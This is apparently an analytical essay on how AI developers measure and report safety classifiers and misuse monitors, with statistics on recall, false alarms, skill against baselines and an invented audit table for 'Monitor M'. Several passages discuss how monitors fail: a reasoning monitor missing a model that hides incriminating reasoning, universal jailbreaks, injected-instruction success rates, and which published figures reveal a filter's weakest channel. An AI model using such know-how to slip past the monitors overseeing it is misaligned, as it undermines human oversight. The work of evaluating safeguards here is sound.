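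OpenAI's test of its misuse monitor also used selected cases, combining borderline conversations from production, conversations from the company's investigators and synthetic examples. Recall on such a set helps show how well the monitor catches difficult cases, but the precision measured on it would not apply to real alerts.

The card includes a test by SecureBio, an outside evaluator, that reports both misses and false alarms. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of benign requests, up from 1%. These figures include the model's own refusals as well as those from its filters. If 0.1% of requests were harmful, the new configuration would be better than the old one only if a miss were at least 220 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss is plausibly that much worse for biological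 weapons, but not for minor offences. SecureBio's benign requests may be harder than ordinary ones, so the threshold in normal use may be lower.

In its best-designed comparison, OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor raised 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives Astra a skill of 0.53, with an interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. These flags are not confirmed cases. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from the monitor's lower recall on Astra. If the monitor caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, the two models could have misbehaved equally often.

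Other cards give less information. OpenAI describes a two-tier cybersecurity monitor in its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but doesn't report its precision or recall. For GPT-5, according to the think tank AEI, OpenAI reported that a monitor of the model's reasoning had a precision of 81% and a recall of 84%. Those figures imply a false positive rate of about 20% if half of the test cases were deceptive, but about 1% if one in twenty were.

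### A guard model's average F1

*HaloGuard 1.0*, which describes the prompt filter discussed in the previous section, reports as its main result an average F1 of 0.909 over seven English benchmarks. The best of eight other open guard models scored 0.870. The comparison doesn't include a simple rule. Flagging every prompt would get a perfect F1 on two of the benchmarks, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, because they contain only harmful prompts. Without these two, HaloGuard's lead over the next-best guard would grow from 0.039 to 0.055.

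The average is a worse guide to false alarms. On a separate multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard model flagged 22.1% of safe prompts in English and 68.5% in Indic languages such as Hindi and Tamil, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks. The published error rates imply that about 43% of prompts in that test were harmful, so flagging everything would have an F1 of 0.60. HaloGuard's F1 was 0.871 in English and 0.662 in Indic languages, so its skill over flagging everything was 0.68 in English but only 0.15 in Indic languages.

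Readers also need to know which threshold produced each figure. The paper reports a false positive rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 7.7% for the larger HaloGuard model in one table, but 3.5% and 9.6% in another. Both pairs could be correct at different thresholds, but a customer can run the model at only one threshold.

### What reporting standards ask for

Reporting standards for medicine and machine learning already cover much of this, though few require a simple baseline. Under STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, researchers report the full table of test results against true diagnoses, with confidence intervals for the error rates. STARD's "reference standard" is the method used to establish the true diagnosis, not a competing method. Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for medical prediction models, researchers cite existing models and report performance for important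 subgroups.

In machine learning, Mitchell and colleagues proposed "model cards" in 2019. Their template includes decision thresholds and results by group but has no entry for a baseline. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist for scientific studies that use machine learning, does require authors to justify their choice of baselines. A developer could cover most of what a good claim needs by combining that requirement with STARD's table of errors. The medical checklists are designed for tests that nobody is trying to defeat, so the developer would need to add a separate entry for results against attackers.

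### A claim for Monitor M

Monitor M is 99% accurate, but a baseline that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate, so reporting accuracy alone would mislead readers. The fuller claim below comes from an invented audit of one million sessions. Its skill figures compare total expenses, excluding running costs, and assume that a review costs 1% of the loss it prevents. Its intervals assume that harmful sessions are independent.

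| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Task and unit | Choose sessions on a chat service for human review; each session is one case |
| Labels | Reviewers checked every session that Monitor M or a reference flagged, plus 100,000 of the rest at random |
| Base rate | 0.1% in this test and in deployment; 50% in the development benchmark, which supplied none of these results |
| References, fixed before the test | No review; a keyword list (recall 40%, false positive rate 0.5%); the previous classifier (90%, 0.8%) |
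| Recall at the deployed threshold | 95% (90% to 97%) |
| False positive rate at the same threshold | 1.0% |
| Precision | 8.7% |
| Skill against no review | 0.85 (0.81 to 0.87) |
| Skill against the keyword list | 0.77 (0.71 to 0.80) |
| Skill against the previous classifier | 0.16 (0.06 to 0.27) |
| Value at other cost-loss ratios | 0.94 at 0.1%; 0.42 at 5%; −0.16 at 10% |
| API sessions (10% of traffic, 0.91% harmful) | Recall 96%, false positive rate 3.0%, value 0.93 |
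| Chat app sessions (90% of traffic, 0.01% harmful) | Recall 84%, false positive rate 0.8%, value 0.06 (about −0.1 to 0.2) |
| Running cost | 2.5 cents a session, compared with 1 cent for the previous classifier |

Monitor M is clearly worth adopting for an operator with no monitor, but the case for replacing the previous classifier with it is much weaker. If a review costs $5 and a loss costs $500, Monitor M's better decisions save about $14,800 per million sessions, but it costs $15,000 more to run.

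The results by product suggest that the operator would do better to run Monitor M only on the API. Per million sessions of total traffic, the monitor saves about $2,500 on the chat app and costs $22,500 to run there, while on the API it saves about $418,000 and costs $2,500. Readers could not reach this conclusion from the overall skill of 0.85.

A developer with room for only two sentences could write: "On live traffic with 0.1% harmful sessions, Monitor M caught 95% of them and flagged 1% of the rest. At a cost-loss ratio of 1%, its skill is 0.85 against no review and 0.16 against our previous classifier."

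### Gaming the number

A developer can raise the skill score without improving the classifier, most easily by choosing a weaker reference. If the unguarded Claude had blocked half of the 10,000 prompts in the 2025 test instead of 14%, the same final success rate of 4.4% would have given a skill of 0.91 instead of 0.95. A vendor could therefore raise its score by demonstrating its filter on a model with poor defences. It could also choose the cost-loss ratio that suits its threshold, or leave out of the report the product where the filter does badly.

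Developers can also fix the references and strata before the test and publish the error rates, as suggested earlier for cost weights. This works as long as someone outside the company holds a dated copy of the plan. A developer could still train on data that resembles the test, and only fresh cases from someone else can prevent that.

### Average skill and the worst case

A more serious objection is that skill is an average, while an attacker needs only one method that works. Within two weeks of publishing the 4.4% figure, Anthropic had an example from a public demonstration, in which 339 experienced participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the guarded model to answer eight forbidden questions. Four succeeded, one of them with a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that works across many requests. Anyone who has such a strategy will succeed close to 100% of the time, whatever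 the average over other attacks.

The result of a search for universal jailbreaks also depends on who searches. Red-teamers in Anthropic's paid programme found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI reports some of its results in a way that suits this problem, counting a defence against n attempted attacks as successful only if all n fail. In an outside test of attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, at least one of 15 attempts succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of cases for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

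The same calculation makes Monitor M look much weaker. With a recall of 95%, it would miss at least one of ten independent attempts 40% of the time. But it would also flag an average of 19 attempts before its first miss, so an operator that suspends accounts after a few confirmed flags would stop many attackers before an attempt got through. Both figures assume independent attempts, and real attempts are not independent, because an attacker may learn from each refusal or keep repeating something that will never work.

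Monitor M's table should therefore have a separate entry for attacks, stating how many people attacked the monitor, for how long, with what access and how many attempts they could make. The skill score should exclude this entry, because a universal jailbreak averaged with a million ordinary sessions would barely change the score.

### Figures that help attackers

Some results are risky to publish. OpenAI keeps an internal report on Astra's safeguards and publishes a version without the details that attackers could use. Overall recall gives an attacker little help, but recall by product, language or topic shows where the classifier is weakest. An attacker who saw Monitor M's table, for instance, would know to use the chat app.

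Secrecy also protects a weak classifier from criticism, so someone outside the developer should see the withheld figures. OpenAI told outside red-teamers which stage of its safeguards had blocked each attempt, and shared its confidential biological threat scenarios with selected third parties. A developer could likewise share its full performance table with selected outside evaluators. The public version could keep the overall error rates, the references and the skill scores, list the withheld entries, and name the evaluators who checked them.
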